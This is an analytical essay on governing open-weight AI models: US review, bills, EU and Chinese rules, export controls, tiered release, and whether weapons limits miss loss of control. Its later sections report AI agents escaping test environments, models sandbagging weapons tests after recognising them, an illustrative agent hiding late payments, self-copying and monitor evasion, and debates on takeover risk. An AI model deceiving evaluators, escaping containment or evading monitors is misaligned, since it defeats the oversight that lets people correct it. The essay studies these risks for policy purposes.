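The US government can stop a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

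If Moonshot had received a similar order after publishing the weights of Kimi K3, it could have closed its own service, but people would have kept their copies. Openness advocates can fairly see this as an advantage. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the June order as a secret letter, issued without warning, that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide. A hospital or company that depended on a downloaded model would not have lost it overnight.

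Developers can't recall public weights, so mistakes in testing before release matter more for open-weight models. In an invented example, tests before release identify 80 of every 100 dangerous models, and experience after release reveals another 15. If all the models are closed, their developers can eventually deal with 95 of them, leaving five in circulation. If the weights are public, it is too late to withdraw the 15 found after release, so 20 remain in circulation. To get the same result for both kinds of model, a regulator would have to test open-weight models much more thoroughly before release.

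The time a judge would need depends on the danger being assessed. A month would probably be enough for a hacking assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, but it would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which novices worked for eight weeks. A judge of biological risk would therefore need either earlier access to the model or evidence that can be gathered faster.

### The American review and its missing models

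The current American review began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not address help with biological or chemical weapons, and it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

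A voluntary review can work much like an approval system. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI could probably have refused, but it had good reason to cooperate because the government had just shut down a rival's models.

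The order did not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that officials finalised in August reportedly exempts some open models from review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption on 5 August. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that it applied to open-weight models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check which models are exempt.

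Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exemption. People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so reviewing them might be pointless. The administration also wants American companies to build open models that can compete with Chinese ones, and a review could discourage them.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees that banning open weights would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign against a ban "overshot its mark". In his view, a developer should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it makes the business decision to publish the weights. For example, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, but the company planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from tests that the older one would have to pass.

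He answers the point about safeguards by saying that people can sometimes remove those of closed models too. This is true but not very persuasive, since a closed developer has a chance to notice and respond. A better answer is that a review could test what the model can do after someone has removed the safeguards, instead of the safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. If the altered model proved dangerous, the developer could still keep the weights private. The exemption therefore removes the review from the models for which it would matter most.

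### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give the government power to block dangerous models, though none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares who would do the testing under each. It does not mention an exemption for open weights in any of the bills.

| Bill | Who would test | How the government could stop a release | What this would mean for open weights |
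|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models | In the July text, publishing weights can require a new risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release | A developer would presumably need approval before publishing the weights |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous models | Testing would come before publication, but a later emergency order could not recall copies |

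The most detailed wording on open weights is in the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. That version lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can require a new assessment, so a company could not rely only on tests it ran while the model was closed. OpenAI's framework allows for the same kind of reassessment.

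The July text also contains a baseline. It counts help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk if the help is "not publicly available" and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The text excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. Under this wording, a developer could not excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's downloadable model already gave the same information. But the phrase "not publicly available" might still let the developer make that argument about other kinds of help, such as writing code. Congress would need to settle this, because the answer determines whether the limit stays fixed or moves with each new release.

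The July text is closer to a cost-benefit test than to a weapons limit. Under it, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that posed a catastrophic risk could therefore still pass, and a very useful model could be allowed more risk than a less useful one.

The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but a developer's obligations also depend on its size. Only developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Licensed outside assessors would examine only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Someone who adapted a powerful downloaded model would have to count the computing power used to train the original, but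 would not need an audit if their AI spending was below the threshold. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, although training a dangerous model will probably become cheaper.

The SAFE AI Act would be the strictest of the three and is the only one with a Republican backer, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, so developers might publish several generations of open-weight models before the tests began.

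Some other proposals would work poorly for open-weight models. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. A company that has released a model's weights cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers.

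Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for mandatory testing and a power to block models. People can support having a judge in principle and still disagree widely about how much power the judge should have.

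### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act already applies to powerful open-weight models. It exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if a model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights.

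A voluntary Code of Practice, finalised in July 2025, helps developers meet these duties. Its safety chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control among the risks to assess. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to people who build on the model, because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor.

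Developers make the first assessment themselves and can publish without the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can later require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This order suits closed models better than open ones. *Beyond the Binary* warns that the Act could create a two-tier system if regulators examined closed models rigorously and gave equally capable open ones little attention.

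China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, also cover both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* says they mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with dangerous abilities. Weapons appear in documents without legal force. The national AI Safety Governance Framework lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI, and the framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab sets red lines for dangerous models. Neither appoints an outside body to judge particular releases. The export controls China proposed in October could change that for hacking, if officials treated publishing a model's weights worldwide as an export.

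### Releasing a model in tiers

Much of this dispute assumes that a judge must either allow or forbid publication. *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and republished in February 2026, proposes several levels of access instead:

- Most models could still come out with open weights.
- If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it.
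- Other researchers could use a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they work with it but never receive the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these levels.

Government institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with experts in subjects such as chemical weapons. Under the proposal, verified downloads would resemble access to medical databases such as UK Biobank, where only approved researchers can get sensitive records. If safeguards improve, developers could later move a model to a more open level.

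The medical comparison understates the danger of a leak, because a single leaked copy of a dangerous model could help attackers anywhere, while leaked patient records harm the people in them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay where they are. But their users lose much of what openness advocates value, including privacy and independence from the developer, so the proposal concedes less to openness than it first appears to.

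Someone also has to assign the tiers. *Beyond the Binary* favors formal international standards but acknowledges that they take a long time to write. Until they exist, its proposal depends on developers agreeing to follow it, so a company that disliked its assigned tier could ignore the decision.

### The free-rider objection

The main objection to any of these arrangements is that one capable developer can undo everyone else's restraint by publishing a dangerous model, which attackers everywhere can then use. The companies that held back may also lose customers to that developer.

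Agreement becomes harder as more developers reach the limit. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of withholding a dangerous model and decides independently. The chance that all of them withhold is then 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Their decisions probably wouldn't be fully independent, since one release makes the next easier to justify, but this would only make further releases more likely after the first.

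This objection is especially strong against an American rule that bound only American companies. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese, so such a rule would not have delayed it. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would lead universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere to build on Chinese models.

Advocates of restriction can reply that even a temporary delay is useful because it gives defenders time, which was Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos Preview. The benefit depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent, so it is greatest when the first developer to reach a dangerous level holds back. Withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro would have given defenders little extra time, judging by Moonshot's own hacking test, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher.

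Developers might also be more willing to hold back a model if they could agree to do it together. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let them coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). This would reduce the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival, at least among the companies that joined.

Chinese developers would have to be included. Amodei thinks this is possible because China shares the interest in preventing biological weapons. That is plausible, since a contagious disease released anywhere could kill people in China. The shared interest in preventing hacking is weaker, because governments hack each other. Lawfare disputes the common assumption that China will not regulate AI. Z.ai and Moonshot have already delayed or weakened models because of the models' hacking ability.

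MacCarthy expects cooperation to last if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", and notes that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. He suggested starting with the two governments' AI safety talks, which were due to begin that September. A limit on biological weapons fits his description better than a general agreement about safe AI. The two governments would still need a way to check each other's models. They could do some of this checking without sharing secrets if developers sold access to their models before publishing the weights.

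### What export controls can and cannot do

Export controls could let a government decide whether a model has crossed the limit, but they have little effect on weights that are already public. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, American export rules generally do not apply to unclassified software or technology posted on a public website. Exceptions include computer files ready for use in machines that make guns. The government could write a similar exception for dangerous models and then punish someone who posted or passed on the weights, but it could not retrieve the copies.

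In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Every stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control, just as a relative limit rises with each release. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

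Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy says two remain after a model is published, namely sites such as Hugging Face, where people find models, and the cloud companies whose computers run them. A ban there would stop most businesses from using a model and make a large one much less convenient for criminals. It would do less against a well-funded group that had saved a copy and had its own computers.

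Controls on publication itself would be more effective but would also do more harm. *Blanket bans on software exports*, a separate article in Just Security, warns that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy the core of open access, while the controls would do little about domestic misuse. It recommends decisions about individual models instead. A government could then leave most open releases alone and stop only the few that failed a weapons test, as long as it tested models before anyone could download them.

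## Whether a weapons limit leaves out autonomy and loss of control

If governments stopped only the models that failed a weapons test, they would let through any model that was dangerous in other ways. Many AI safety researchers worry less about people misusing models than about AI systems that nobody can stop or correct. A weapons limit would protect people from such systems only if the models most helpful to attackers were also the ones most likely to escape control.

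### Misuse, autonomy and loss of control

Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm. The harmful aim comes from the person, whether the model is working as its developer intended or the person has removed its safeguards. Autonomy is a model's ability to work on a task for hours or days without anyone directing each step. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

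Suppose a wholesaler gives an AI agent access to its bank account to pay suppliers. If a dishonest manager tells the agent to pay a company that doesn't exist, that is misuse. If the agent pays the right suppliers for a month without anyone checking, that is autonomy, and probably what the wholesaler wanted. If the agent starts hiding late payments because it has learned to aim for a perfect record, it is acting against the wholesaler's intentions, but someone can still switch it off. This becomes a loss of control only if nobody can switch it off, perhaps because the agent has copied itself to other computers.

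Autonomy increases the danger from both misuse and loss of control. A criminal can do more with an agent that works for hours unattended, and an agent with the wrong aims can do more before anyone notices. But a limit on autonomy would deprive honest customers of much more than a limit on weapons help would, because almost all of them would like a model that can finish a long job alone and few need one that understands dangerous viruses.

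### What weapons tests can miss

The case against relying on a weapons limit can be put like this:

1. A weapons limit measures how much a model helps a person who wants to do harm.
2. An AI system could escape human control without anybody wanting it to.
3. A model could therefore pass every weapons test and still be dangerous.

The first premise fits biological and chemical limits best, since most of them ask how much further a novice or an expert would get with a model. It fits cyber limits less well. OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" cyber level because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testing for that ability gives some evidence of how a model might act alone, even if the developer set the limit with criminals in mind.

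Some evidence supports the second premise. In 2026, AI agents left their test environments. OpenAI's closed models got into Hugging Face's systems without instructions to target them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate. No criminal was behind this, but the models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and people were able to stop them. This shows that an AI system can do harm nobody asked for, though it was far from a permanent loss of control.

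The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a model can have the abilities needed to escape control without the abilities that weapons tests measure. If the two always developed together, a weapons test would catch both. They may not, because developers can remove one and keep the other. A developer that filters virology out of its training data may produce a model that fails biology tests but plans, writes software and deceives people as well as an unfiltered model. As developers get better at removing weapons knowledge, evaluators will learn less about a model's other abilities from a low weapons score.

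A failure of control could even defeat the weapons limit. Meta's current framework lists the ability to recognise a test and change behaviour in response as one that could contribute to loss of control. A model with this ability might deliberately do badly on a weapons test. If its developer then published the weights, people could discover its hidden weapons ability later, when nobody could recall the model.

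Most weapons limits also take effect only when a developer is about to release a model, which is too late if the model escapes during training or while the company's own staff are using it. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That requirement would apply long before a developer decides whether to publish the weights.

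### Why Meta left out loss of control, and then added it

Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Meta explained that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes, not on "a wide range of theoretical risks" from abilities that its technology might never plausibly have. To be included, a risk had to meet four conditions:

- Meta could identify a plausible route to the harm and simulate at least part of it.
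- The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Nobody could already cause it with existing tools.
- Its effects would be immediate, or impossible to prevent once it had happened.

Meta did not say which condition loss of control had failed to meet. It was probably the first, because nobody had a well-tested account of how an AI system would escape. Choosing risks this way was a reasonable use of limited effort, and models were much less capable then. But a fairly likely risk can fail the first condition because researchers haven't studied it enough. Meta also defined a threat scenario as a way for "threat actors" to bring about a catastrophe, which left little room for one that nobody intended.

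In its 2025 framework, Meta planned to account for models that might deceive its testers, and for the possibility that automated AI research would make models more capable. But it treated both as complications in measuring weapons and cyber risks, and set no separate limit for either.

The April 2026 framework added loss of control as a third area. Meta defines this as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and having no feasible way to regain control. The new definition of a threat scenario mentions threat actors only "as relevant". Meta looks for the failure of two protections rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. These are its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation. It could lose the first if models improved faster than it could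 test them, and the second if a model disabled the monitors or learned to avoid them.

Meta tests for this in two stages. It first checks whether a model has basic abilities, such as finishing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or secretly carrying out a second task alongside its assigned one. A model with any of these abilities then goes on to harder, more realistic tests.

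Meta also measures a model's tendencies, since a model that can deceive people is not necessarily likely to do so. Its illustrative thresholds are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misbehaviour by agents. Such tests try to provoke bad behaviour, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model would misbehave half the time in ordinary use. Even so, these limits are lenient for a risk that Meta calls catastrophic.

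Meta's framework still has no threshold for a model that spreads itself to other computers, which many people would picture as loss of control. Meta lists models copying their own weights, models acquiring money or computing power, and the gradual loss of human oversight as subjects for further research, because it thinks the available tests are too immature yet.

Meta also thinks loss of control may be about equally likely under any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, whereas it expects cyber, chemical and biological disasters to come mainly from adversaries. If that is right, keeping the weights private does much less to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse. Private weights would still matter after control is lost, because a developer can't shut down other people's copies of an open model that starts to misbehave.

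### How other frameworks treat it

Google's approach has changed in the same direction as Meta's, but the change began earlier. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, mainly concerned misuse. The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) added a first approach to the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now separates misuse from a combined category of misalignment and automated AI research. It sets a threshold where a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

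Google also treats marginal risk differently in the two categories. When it decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do, but it does not list this consideration for misalignment. This makes sense because an attacker who already has a capable model gains little from a second one, while a second misaligned model is another system that might escape. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping in a year, the chance that at least one escaped would be 1.99%, almost double. The increase would be smaller if the models were similar enough that they tended to fail together.

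Google can still publish a model that reaches a threshold in either category. It can accept weaker protection of the weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. That judgment would be hard to defend for a model that could replace any of Google's own AI research teams. Google recommends exceptional security for such a model because unrestricted access could let someone reach far more powerful AI in a short time.

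Anthropic's threshold depends on where people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to act alone and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic worries that such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects the danger to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The same model might be well below the threshold on a hobbyist's computer. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who will rely on the model or what access they will give it, so the developer would have to plan for the riskiest likely use.

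OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement, which OpenAI says could create new challenges for human control. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards only as "Research Categories". The blogger thezvi strongly disliked this change, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging too quickly for OpenAI to treat it as an immature risk. OpenAI had to pause training over its models' autonomous behaviour 16 months later, which supports the criticism.

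The second document, OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes loss of control as a full category with three tiers. A model in the middle tier does complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many forms of detection. In the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. It wrote the document to meet legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice, so regulation is probably one reason it includes the category.

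| Framework | Does it include loss of control? | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | No | Covers cyber, chemical and biological risks |
| Meta, 2026 | Yes | Tests for evasion of evaluation and monitoring; self-copying needs more research |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned systems | Recommends a strong argument that sabotage will not happen |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Partly, through self-improvement | Leaves autonomy and self-copying as research topics |
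| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Yes | Has three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Google, 2026 | Yes, together with automated AI research | Requires risk assessments and, if needed, more safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes | Makes it one of the risks that developers assess |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025 | Yes | Treats it as a main area of risk alongside misuse |

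The framework for open-weight models that Z.ai helped to write takes its red lines from the one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, so it presumably covers loss of control too. Few of these documents now leave it out altogether, but their limits on weapons are still more definite. A developer usually has a list of safeguards to apply if its model could help a novice make a known weapon, but if the model might be able to evade oversight, the developer often has to start by working out how to test for that.

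### Whether a cyber limit would catch the same models

One reply is that a cyber limit already covers much of the danger. To escape from a secure computer, a model would have to find a weakness, gain access to other machines and avoid detection, and cyber tests measure most of these skills. A model that always fails partway through a simulated network attack would probably also fail to break out of a well-protected laboratory.

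OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a limit written mainly with attackers in mind also led the company to guard against its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how evidence of critical hacking ability, together with the Hugging Face incident, led the company to isolate its research systems more strictly, monitor models more closely and demand stronger evidence that they behave as intended. Its monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the work.

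But a model would not need to hack anything if people had already given it the access it needed. An agent that manages a company's servers can legitimately access them, and staff who have relied on it for years may no longer be able to check its work. A cyber test would not detect this kind of loss of control, which is why Anthropic's threshold includes how much people rely on a system.

The reply is also weaker for open weights. A model must be very good at hacking to escape from OpenAI's research systems, but a much less capable one could escape from a poorly secured home computer. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Someone who runs a downloaded model can avoid that expense by not monitoring it. A relative limit like Moonshot's would not help either, because it rises as closed models improve.

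OpenAI did not think its cyber threshold was enough, and wrote in August that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate measures for containing models during research, testing their alignment before staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Whether closed models would give a warning

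Another reply is that closed models will become dangerously autonomous first. This has been true so far, since Astra is closed and open models generally follow months later. If loss of control is mainly a danger at the frontier, restrictions on open weights would target the wrong developers.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds that the delay could protect people. If closed developers learned to make their models reliably safe, they would have about six months to warn everyone about the coming open models and prepare for them. Their own models would still be stronger and could help contain an open model that misbehaved.

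The delay is worth much less if the closed models are themselves out of control, and Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, including the large companies. A warning also helps only if it changes what other developers do. A company that had promised only to observe a weapons limit could hear that models of a certain ability tend to resist shutdown and still publish its own model after testing it for weapons uplift and finding none.

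### Ryan Greenblatt's case for accepting a terrible cost

In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help novices make weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, then considered what would happen if companies published the weights of models at that level. He expected about 100,000 more deaths a year than if nobody published such models and closed ones had good safeguards. He still thought the benefits would probably outweigh the harms, and that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against these releases.

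Greenblatt's estimate comes mostly from a small chance of a very large disaster. He put the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would take an increase of about 0.33 points. He also considered worse outcomes, such as one attack inspiring others, and stressed that the figure was very uncertain because it depends on how many competent people would try.

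He did not think the ordinary benefits of open weights could justify this. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, the releases would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to world economic output, beyond what the same models would add as closed products, and he doubted that they would.

The danger from later, much more powerful systems changed his answer. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected perhaps 20% of humanity to die from takeover and other causes connected with AI. Open weights might reduce that risk in two ways. Researchers outside the companies could retrain the models, study them without refusals and examine how they work internally. The public would also see more clearly what AI can do, and might take the danger more seriously.

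With a world population of about 8 billion, a 20% expected loss is 1.6 billion people. To save 100,000 lives on average, a year of open releases would need to reduce that loss by only one part in 16,000, so someone can expect a policy to cause 100,000 deaths a year and still think it might be worth it. But the conclusion is fragile, because an equally small increase in takeover risk would double the expected deaths instead of offsetting them. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could raise the risk by helping outsiders make AI more capable. Nobody can currently measure effects this small, so the answer depends largely on a judgement about whether open releases raise or lower the risk.

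One objection to Greenblatt's argument was that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could publish small models, filter the biology out of their training data and keep most of the research benefit. But outside researchers may use large models more as their tools improve. Greenblatt himself said that open weights would be much less valuable if closed developers gave safety researchers better access, which would be a far cheaper way to get the same research.

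He called the releases a large tax in blood for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He wanted developers to test for the danger, filter virology data and support screening of synthetic DNA orders. He also favored pressing companies to keep promises they had already made. His position is therefore compatible with holding Meta or OpenAI to its existing weapons limit, though he would not try to persuade other companies to adopt one.

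Greenblatt would draw the line mainly at autonomy. He thought open releases would probably become harmful once models could make AI research significantly faster, perhaps by 50%, or could copy themselves and survive without help. He also expected much greater biological danger once models could speed up the development of new weapons. His view challenges a limit based on novice uplift, because it suggests that developers may be restricting models too early for one danger while having no agreed limit for a larger one.

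### Scott Alexander's case for saving political effort

Alexander reached a similar recommendation in August 2026 for a different reason. He thinks open weights will probably prove unsustainable, but that people who fear AI takeover should not use up their influence on trying to restrict them. His argument runs as follows:

1. The public resists even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, but demands strong action once a first, smaller disaster has happened.
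2. Campaigning for early action is therefore costly, and is worth it only if waiting for that first disaster would be too late.
3. A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and learning to control it could take years, so waiting would be too late.
4. Criminals who misused open models would cause visible damage before they could cause a catastrophe, so governments would have time to react.
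5. Campaigners should therefore concentrate on takeover.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Alexander applies it to hacking and, with less confidence, to biological attacks. He notes that the median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero, and that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments panic and ban everything.

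The median is a poor guide here. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed a million people, the median death toll would be zero and the average 1,000. Greenblatt's estimate depends on that kind of rare event. Alexander accepts that an enormous attack is possible, but he expects smaller ones to come first.

Alexander gives the strongest counterargument himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attack between the time AI makes them twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. Suppose, for illustration, that there is normally one serious attempt every two years and that this period lasts a year. If attempts happen at random, the chance of no warning is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI would also encourage more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts, the chance of no warning would fall to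 about 37%, which is still high. He also expects hacking to alarm the public before any biological attack does. That might lead to a ban on open weights in time, unless the public saw AI as only a computer security problem.

His argument allows a reply to the objection that governments could not recall the model used in the first attack. If governments acted early enough, the copies still in circulation would be of a model that had only doubled the danger, and worse models would never be released. The reply fails if attackers could improve the old model through further training, or if developers in other countries kept publishing models.

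Alexander also has a positive reason for patience. He compares people who own their AI to independent farmers and people who rent it from a few companies to serfs, and he thinks openness advocates deserve a chance to show that their defences work. He would still tell people honestly what he expects to happen, and support good policies that happened to restrict open weights. He says most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on the question.

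Neither argument shows that a weapons limit is a bad idea. Alexander's is about the effort a political campaign takes, and campaigners need not spend any on a developer that adopts a limit voluntarily. But the two writers do cast doubt on a common assumption about who wants open weights restricted, because they show that some of the people most afraid of losing control of AI do not think weapons uplift is worth fighting over.

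### A limit on ability itself

If weapons limits miss loss of control, developers could set a separate limit for it. Amodei wants tests for both open and closed models to include alignment, and Google may accept a risk if a model seems very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Such evidence is useful for a closed model, but it may not hold for an open one, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and change its tendencies. An open-weight developer would need to show either that the model was too weak to escape control even after retraining, or that its good behaviour was very hard to train away.

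OpenAI has proposed something closer to a limit on ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new capability threshold. The proposal would apply even to a model that no criminal had used, so it addresses the danger that weapons limits leave out.

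Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks it amounts to having no limits at all. This criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer that could not demonstrate its safeguards. The first principle is more open to it, because a limit set "relative to people" could rise as people became more capable with AI's help, just as a marginal-risk limit rises with each new release. OpenAI also suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might roughly measure general ability, but two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hide their behaviour and in whether they would try.
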